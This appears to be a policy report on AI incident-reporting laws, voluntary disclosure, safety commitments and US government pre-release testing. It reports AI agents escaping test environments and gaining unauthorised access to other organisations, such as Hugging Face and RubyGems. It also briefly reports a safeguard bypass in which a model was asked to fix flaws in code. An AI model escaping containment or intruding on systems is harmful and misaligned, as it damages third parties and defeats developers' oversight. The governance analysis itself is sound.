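The EU entries assume that the AI Act covers internal testing, which some lawyers dispute. The code's five-day limit applies to serious cybersecurity breaches. In its first report, the developer would describe its response and give the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. It would send updates at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. California and New York require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

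As the first row shows, an AI agent could escape and hack another company without its developer having to file an incident report in either state, if nobody was injured, the damage stayed below the catastrophic level and the agent did not deceive the developer. The 24-hour rule applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident. Read literally, it would not cover an escaped agent that was about to injure someone for the first time. The developer might mention the escape in its next summary of risks from internal use, but that could be months later.

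None of the three laws requires a developer to warn a company that its agent has attacked, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, might. The reports are confidential, so the public may also not learn of an attack for a long time.

### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

A similar case is already testing the EU's rules. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

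OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed in September that the company had not filed a formal report on an earlier incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. The company also had not reported an incident in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum.

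Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is possible under the law because neither episode clearly caused any of the harms listed in Article 3. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Regulators would want to know about another escape even if it did little damage, because the same containment failure could do more damage another time.

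The Commission first used its enforcement powers in late August, when it demanded information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not name the companies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the Euronews report. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in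 environments that the models cannot break out of.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. The Commission has officially confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

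Virkkunen argued in October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some lawyers doubt this because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Both sets of incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and neither company planned for its agents to attack anyone.

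The Commission has some good replies. The exemption covers only work done before a model's release, so it gives a company little protection if the escaped model was already on sale. Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission of some models before they have finished training them, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply before release. The Act's preamble also calls for measures throughout a model's life. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could also treat the escapes as evidence that the companies had assessed the risks of their internal research badly.

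That route looks more promising than penalising the escapes themselves, but it is untested, and timing may also be a problem. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July, before the Commission could fine anyone, so the company could argue that the penalties do not apply to earlier conduct. Its conduct since 2 August, including how fully it answered the formal requests, would be easier to penalise. But if a court accepted the broad reading of the exemption, the Commission might not be able to enforce the Act against the developer of an unreleased model until the model went on sale, even if the model had already hacked a real company.

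## Disclosure when no law requires it

If an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers, its developer may have no duty to report this to California or New York. The developer then decides whom to tell, if anyone, and how much to say. It can publish what it knows, tell a government in confidence, inform an outside evaluator or rival developers, warn the people affected before telling the public, or stay silent.

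### The options

| Option | Who finds out | Why they might believe it | Cost to the developer | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Everyone, including attackers and rivals | Anyone can check, if the developer includes enough evidence | Lost secrets, bad publicity, perhaps lawsuits | No |
| Tell a government in confidence | Officials, and anyone they pass it to | Officials can ask for proof, if they have experts to judge it | Risk of leaks or new regulation | No, but it can stop sharing more |
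| Tell an evaluator | A few specialists, then readers of their report | The specialists see the evidence, and readers have to trust them | Staff time, security risk, perhaps a harsh verdict | Partly, if the contract limits publication |
| Tell rivals | Competitors | They have the skill to test the claim | A lost advantage and some legal risk | No |
| Warn affected parties first | People who can fix the problem, then everyone | They can often test their own systems | Rises with the number of people warned | Only the date of publication |
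| Stay silent | Nobody, unless someone leaks it | There is no claim to believe | Nothing at first, a great deal if it comes out | Yes, but not the lost time |

Warning affected parties first works well for an ordinary software flaw, because the software's maker can repair it before attackers learn of it. Anthropic took this approach when it gave Mythos Preview to partner organisations so they could fix flaws in their software. The approach works badly when millions of people need the warning, because a warning sent to that many people cannot be kept secret.

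A government can keep a developer's disclosure secret from the public, but the developer can't control what officials do with it. An intelligence agency might even prefer exploiting a flaw to having it fixed.

A company's assessment of a rival's models can be credible because the company gains little by flattering a competitor. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 for misalignment and a tendency to make up facts, and that both companies posted about the work on their blogs. However, when two companies test each other, both have a reason to be lenient.

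When a developer puts off a disclosure for another week, other people lose a week they could have used to protect themselves. Waiting is tempting because silence is the easiest option to reverse, but if an outsider reveals the problem first, the developer also has to explain why it said nothing, as OpenAI found with the RubyGems incident.

### The unravelling argument

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that companies will often disclose their quality even when no law requires it. Good companies want buyers to tell them apart from bad ones, and once the good ones disclose, buyers become suspicious of the rest.

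Suppose five firms have safety quality of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Each firm knows its own quality. Buyers know only the range, so they value a silent firm at the average of all the silent firms. Disclosure is free, and buyers can check whatever a firm discloses.

If all five firms stay silent, buyers value each at 30, the average quality. Firm 50 can gain 20 by proving its quality, so it discloses. The average of the four silent firms is then 25, so firm 40 gains 15 by disclosing. That lowers the average to 20, so firm 30 discloses. Firm 20 would now be valued at 15 if it stayed silent, so it discloses too. Only firm 10 remains, and it gains nothing by disclosing because buyers have already worked out its quality. Economists call this unravelling.

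Now suppose that disclosure costs each firm 6.

| Firm | Its value if it stays silent | Gain from speaking if disclosure is free | Gain if disclosure costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 14 |
| 40 | 25 | 15 | 9 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | −1 |
| 10 | 10, or 15 if firm 20 is also silent | 0 | −11 |

Firms 10 and 20 stay silent, and buyers value both at 15. Firm 20 is worth 20, but disclosing would cost it 6 and raise its valuation by only 5. Firm 10 benefits because buyers can't distinguish it from firm 20. If disclosure cost more than 20, even the best firm would stay silent.

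The argument fails completely if buyers can't check claims and firms can lie without consequence. Every firm then claims a quality of 50, so buyers learn nothing from the claims and value all five at 30, as they did before any firm made a claim.

### Does the argument apply to frontier AI?

Developers can prove what their models can do more easily than they can prove that the models are safe, because customers can try a released model for themselves. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that all 16 companies they assessed had reported on their models' capabilities, which the researchers attribute to market forces. Only five had published adequate evidence of any of three measures for protecting model weights. An outsider can't easily test that protection without trying to steal the weights. But describing it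 in detail could help a thief, so the low figure may reflect the risk of disclosure as much as the difficulty of checking.

Some safety claims become easier to check when a developer makes them more specific. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* describes how a company could turn the promises in its framework into "controls", which are specific measures a reviewer can look for. For example, a promise to protect a model's weights might become a rule that two people must approve every copy. It is harder to turn a claim that a model won't try to escape human control into measures like these.

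California can penalize a large developer for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and investors can sue a company that misleads them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company has little reason to invent such a warning, although it may include one partly to protect itself from lawsuits.

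The cost of disclosure probably varies widely between developers, and the company with the best safety methods may have the most to lose by revealing them. Suppose the cost in the example is 25 for firm 50 and still 6 for the others. If every firm is silent at first, firm 50 would get 25 by disclosing and 30 by staying silent, so it stays silent. Firm 40 discloses, which leaves the silent firms with an average of 27.5. Firm 30 would get less than that by disclosing, so no more firms disclose. Buyers who took silence as a sign of poor safety would then be wrong about the best firm.

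The argument also depends on people noticing silence and drawing the right conclusion from it. Researchers who score companies on disclosure do notice, because they mark missing information as zero. Ordinary readers may be more generous. In Xu and Dong's experiment, a blog post with only vague promotional claims still scored above the midpoint for transparency. Buyers who care more about a model's abilities than its safety may also notice the silence and buy anyway.

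Outsiders often don't know that there is anything to disclose. On 28 November 2026, a week before Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their cryptographic discoveries, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) discussed speculation that AI companies were holding back dangerous results and gave a reason to doubt it. The companies may well have had the results by then, but Cook couldn't tell, because companies with nothing to report would have been silent too.

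This uncertainty can stop the unravelling even when disclosure is free and easy to check. Suppose each of the five firms has a 50% chance of having test results, and buyers can't tell which firms do. Firms 30, 40 and 50 disclose their results if they have them. Firms 10 and 20 stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish them from firms that never ran the tests. Buyers then value a silent firm at about 26, so neither firm 10 nor firm 20 would gain by disclosing. A law that requires developers to run certain tests would therefore make silence more informative, even if it didn't require them to publish the results.

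### The White House commitments of 2023

Governments have often asked developers to promise disclosure instead of requiring it by law. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find flaws, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward people who report vulnerabilities, and publish reports on what their models can and can't do.

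Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' wording. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only evidence that the companies had published themselves by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

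The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but their scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. The average for rewarding people who report vulnerabilities was only 34%, which is surprising because a reward works only if people know about it.

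All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information because they had joined a consortium run by a US government institute, but only seven belonged to one that demonstrably shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with a government, because they had agreed to let the institute test their models.

A company could have kept its promise and still scored low. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence of what they did, and some may have protected their weights well without saying how. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%, but the members may have been doing more of what they promised before they signed, so their higher scores don't prove that the promise changed anything. The companies averaged 92% on labelling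 AI-made images and audio, partly because those that made no image or audio models got the marks automatically.

The commitments were so vague that even a willing company might not have known when it had kept them. One was to work on "protecting children", with no indication of how much work would be enough. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that they have been met, fit each company's kind of business, and give the public a way to check. For example, six months after signing, each company could publish a report on what it has done.

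### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments obtained more specific promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that companies agreed to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk and say what they would do if a model reached one. If they couldn't bring the risk below the threshold, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to publish safety frameworks setting this out. Of the 20 companies that eventually signed, eight had not published one by November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories.

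Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, so a failure rate of 40% is a bad sign for the promises they can't check. It also gives some reason to doubt that the market punishes silence very heavily, although nobody has measured what the eight companies lost by not publishing.

The frameworks that developers did publish often commit them to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

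A company that copied the best practice from each of the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%. At least one company had already promised each of those practices, which answers the objection that the standard was simply too high for a young industry. The gap between the median score and the score for the combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% compared with 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, a practice that is familiar in other industries and needs no scientific breakthrough.

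The wording of many frameworks also makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken them. Companies write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and often don't say who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measure their risk relative to competitors, so they can lower their standards when a competitor does without breaking any promise. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

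The study measures what companies promise, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. The researchers also based their criteria on a proposal that some of them had helped write, so other experts might weight the items differently. But California now penalizes large developers that break their own frameworks, and a framework that commits a company to very little is hard to break, so the vagueness matters whatever the exact scores.

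### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump now uses for AI. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

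The accord calls for four layers of checks at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that tests whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
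- an independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. The accord creates no new legal duties, although it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

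The four layers address some of the weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues found, especially the lack of internal audit. But they mostly move information within a company. As Mascellino describes the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to disclose the findings to the public or a government. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells AI audits, so stricter rules for auditors could help her business, but the question matters when the company under review chooses and pays its reviewer.

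Another problem is that a board committee can act on safety warnings only if someone passes them on. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The accord had no published timetable until December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and that they set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. In January, journalists can ask each company who its auditor is, though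 finding out what the auditor examined will be harder.

### A proposal for regular reports to the British government

Promises like these usually let the company decide what to tell officials and when. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone set out a voluntary scheme with a fixed list of information to share and a fixed timetable. They had interviewed think-tank researchers, civil servants and staff at AI companies. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the proposal soon after three leading developers had promised the British government early access to their models.

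Developers would send a "training run report" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then the government's AI policy unit. The scheme would cover only new models that used an especially large amount of computing power or had especially general abilities. Each report would contain two kinds of information:

- **Abilities:** the model's intended uses and its scores on relevant tests, all the evaluations the developer had run and their results, who ran them, and what safeguards were in place at the time.
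- **Computing power:** the number of operations and hours of training, the number and type of chips, how the developer connected them, and where they were and who provided them.

The developer would send a first version before training began, update it during training, and send fuller versions before and after release. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted officials to have at least a month's notice of both training and release, if possible. Officials could then prepare for a model's likely effects while the developer was still building it.

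They argued that early access to a finished model was no substitute for these reports. Officials might lack the skill to repeat some of the developer's tests, and they couldn't learn from using a model how much computing power had gone into it. They would also get the model too late to plan for it.

The team would be small, with a policy manager and two technical experts. Only a few trusted members of the Office would see the full reports. They would turn what they learned into recommendations for other parts of government, such as regulators, standards bodies and national security advisers. The developers and the Office would agree in advance on how officials could use each piece of information and who else could see it.

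Mulani and Whittlestone worried that the information might leak to competitors or criminals. Like Kolt and colleagues, they also worried that developers might avoid tests that could embarrass them. They suggested assurances about how the government would use the reports, and perhaps some protection from legal liability. They preferred a voluntary scheme with a single recipient, partly because they thought compulsory or duplicate reporting might reduce the quality of what companies shared.

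The record of the 2023 commitments suggests that relying on voluntary participation was optimistic. A developer that expected bad results could leave the scheme when officials most needed its report. The fixed list would help, because officials would notice if a company that had sent the previous three reports did not send the next, but they might not notice if a company that had never joined started training a dangerous model. President Biden's order, while it was in force, dealt with that problem in the United States by making similar reports compulsory.

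### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they told the US government first and later issued a joint statement that named no algorithms. Publishing the method could have helped criminals and hostile governments attack systems that nobody had yet replaced, but saying nothing would have left people relying on those systems for longer.

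The attacks on HAWK and AES that Anthropic published in July did not affect any production systems, according to its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The December weaknesses affect cryptography in use, so publishing them would have been far more dangerous.

Warning everyone affected privately wasn't practical either, because nearly everyone who uses the internet may depend on these systems. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so software makers can't simply repair them. Organisations have to move to different algorithms, which can take years. Even after the move, someone might use a published method to read old messages they had intercepted and stored. The companies may therefore have reason to withhold the method for much longer than an ordinary software flaw.

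The joint statement gave the public some useful information without describing the attack. It said that the new post-quantum standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, were unaffected because they rest on different mathematics. It also said that the weaknesses had no connection with Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of those standards. That cleared up a confusion that had been unsettling the markets. The statement advised moving to the new standards soon. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic disaster was imminent.

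Readers couldn't check the discovery, but they had better reasons to believe it than they have for most company announcements. Researchers at two competing companies found weaknesses separately, and US authorities issued a public warning in response. The companies also promised to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to move critical systems sooner. The move is expensive, so the promise suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously. Outsiders can check part of the move, because anyone who connects to a company's website can see which encryption it offers.

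Telling the US government first had drawbacks. Users in other countries had to rely on Washington to warn their governments, and an intelligence agency that learns of a secret weakness may be able to use it for spying. In this case US officials publicly urged a faster move to the new standards, which would make the weakness less useful to spies. But without the exact timeline, outsiders can't tell whether officials delayed the warning.

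*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) appeared the day before the joint statement and made the argument that the companies went on to cite. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She thought it essential to disclose discoveries carefully when they threaten systems in use, particularly if people need time to respond. But she opposed slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few AI companies.

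The companies used Goldwasser's argument to defend continuing their research. It supports that, but it gives less support to prolonged secrecy. If others can make the same discovery, withholding the method delays them only for a limited time, and nobody knows how long. Goldwasser also wrote that much of cryptography's strength comes from open inquiry and independent review, and she wanted AI companies and security agencies to work with academic cryptographers. The joint statement describes close work with the government but doesn't mention independent cryptographers. The companies could show the results to a few of them in confidence, which would give the public a judgement from people who neither built the models nor work for a government.

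## Voluntary access for governments before release

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to tell US officials about their cryptographic findings. A developer can go further and let officials test a model before its release. The EU has legal powers to examine models, but the United States and Britain have no law that requires a developer to hand over an unreleased frontier model, so their testers depend on arrangements that both governments call voluntary.

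### Three tests of whether access is voluntary

An arrangement is fully voluntary if it passes three tests:

1. The developer can refuse without penalty. A penalty could be a fine, but also a lost government contract or an order under some other law that takes a product off the market.
2. The developer knows the terms in advance, including which models the arrangement covers, how long testing lasts, who sees the results and what happens if testers find a problem.
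3. The developer can contest a decision. It gets reasons and can put its case to someone other than the official who decided.

Clear terms and a right to contest decisions matter most when a developer can't refuse, because a company that can leave a bad arrangement has little need to appeal. An ordinary licensing law removes the freedom to refuse, but it usually has public criteria and lets companies challenge decisions in court. A scheme that is voluntary only in name may offer no real freedom to refuse, no public criteria and no way to go to court, which leaves developers with less protection than a licensing law would.

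### The agreements with the US and British institutes

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have let it test models before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with its American counterpart, then called the AI Safety Institute. *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the memorandums gave the institute access to new models before and after release.

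The US agreements of 2024 come close to passing all three tests. Other frontier developers declined to join, apparently without consequences. The two companies that signed knew the terms and had little to contest, because the institute could report its findings but could not stop a release. The public gained less from the agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that they did not provide for public transparency about testing. The US and British institutes published joint reports on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model in late 2024, but the agreements did not require them to.

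The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Its main work hardly changed, and the centre still tests whether models could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or chemical weapons.

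On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements allow testing before release, further assessments afterwards and related research. The Commerce Department had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect instructions from Lutnick and the president's AI action plan, but it did not disclose the details.

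Government testers reportedly receive more access than customers do. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the three companies will supply models with reduced or disabled safeguards. Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that Microsoft and government scientists will also develop shared datasets and procedures for testing the company's models. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the British institute.

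Little of this work reaches the public. CAISI said in May that it had completed 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, but *US to safety test new AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* does not name the models. CAISI has published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so it can evidently report results when it chooses to.

By the time of the May agreements, developers also had more reason to worry about refusing, because news had just broken that the White House was considering an order under which new models might need clearance. In Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), sources at leading companies said that they were cooperating, and that the labs saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". They also wanted to get AI tools to network defenders more quickly. A company that signs because it fears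 something worse is still making a choice, but it can no longer assume that refusing has no consequences.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a testing scheme with developers. Most of the scheme is in section 3.

| Question | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
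|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | "Covered frontier models", whose hacking abilities reach a threshold on a classified benchmark | The threshold, and any danger other than cyberattacks |
| Who decides? | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials | How a developer could challenge the decision |
| How long does the government get? | Up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners" | When the general public may have it |
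| Who are the trusted partners? | Developers and the government choose them together | The criteria, and how long the partners' early access lasts |
| What protects the model? | Requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure | The requirements themselves |

The 30 days come before the model's release to trusted partners, such as companies that operate power grids or banks. Many news reports wrongly described them as a review before public release. In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the legal scholar J. Benton Heath points out that the order doesn't specify when anyone else gets the model. The government and a developer could agree to restrict it to a small group indefinitely.

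The order lets a developer refuse to take part. It calls the framework voluntary, sets no penalty for staying out, and states that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that statement limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and agencies can use some of those powers to take a model off the market.

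The order does a poor job of making its terms known to developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development counts as covered, but the benchmark is classified, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A company planning a launch may therefore not know in advance whether the scheme applies to it.

The order also gives developers no way to contest a designation. Section 5 says the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Executive orders routinely include such a clause, and it does little harm when a company is free to leave.

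The Congressional Research Service also noted that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the thirty-day review might be too short to find the risks. Rare failures would be hard to find in that time.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers, export controls, which can restrict who receives a technology, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that a letter barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

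A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which they had described to the company only verbally. The method involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and judged that the flaws it revealed were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over such narrow weaknesses would halt almost all new releases in the industry.

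That account comes from a company with a product to defend, and the government may have had evidence it could not share. Even if officials were right about the danger, the procedure was poor, because Anthropic did not know beforehand what kind of weakness would trigger a withdrawal, and the letter didn't give it enough detail to respond.

Anthropic had given governments access to Fable 5 before the withdrawal. In the weeks before launch, the US government and the British institute both helped to attack the model's safeguards, and Anthropic counted thousands of hours of such testing in total. The withdrawal therefore can't be explained simply as punishment for refusing access, and it showed other developers that cooperating before a release gives no assurance about what happens afterward.

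Anthropic negotiated the return of its models. On 27 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of organisations, according to MeriTalk, a news service that covers government technology. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote to the company on 30 June that exporting the models no longer required a licence. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

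### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House's science policy office and the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI to release the model in stages. Quartz (2026) reported that the first stage would include 20 partners, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the government was approving access customer by customer.

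On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing the model first to a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. It had planned to release the model to everyone that day. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives also told reporters the voluntary framework promised in the executive order did not exist yet.

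Altman told staff in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that OpenAI had started working with the administration on the release before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't have been the only reason it cooperated. That fear may still have been one reason OpenAI accepted a request it disliked.

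The restrictions lasted about two weeks. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. A White House official disputed that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The official was probably right about the law, since the order contains no licensing power. But a company can wait for approval it doesn't legally need if it expects trouble from launching without it. Nobody outside the talks knows what the government would have done if OpenAI had launched on 26 June as planned, and OpenAI may not have known either.

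Officials also seem to have played a large part in choosing who got early access to models. Under the executive order, developers and the government select trusted partners together. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House maintained that the process was voluntary.

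### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. When asked about this, a White House official replied that the lack of classification didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

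What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended briefings on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports these terms:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- During the 30-day review, only a limited number of employees can use the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.
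- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

The limits on staff access and the detailed logs address some security worries about outside testing. The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas a developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported the next day that officials were considering including open models.

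Officials also encouraged companies to share models that were as close to release as possible. That makes the tests more relevant to the product customers will get, but the tests then miss any earlier period of internal use.

The arrangement is clearer than it was in June only to companies that attended the August briefings, which now know at least some of the terms. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will get the details. Semafor found concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for review because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

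The secrecy drew complaints from groups that rarely agree on AI policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, objected in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally favours light regulation, accepted in the Daily Signal's report that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

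Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the likelihood that the framework would change as the technology developed. The security argument is strong for the benchmark, since an adversary could learn from a published list of test tasks which abilities the NSA worries about, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on those tasks. It is much weaker for matters such as how long a review lasts or how a company can object. The prospect of changes is also a weak reason for secrecy, since agencies often revise public rules.

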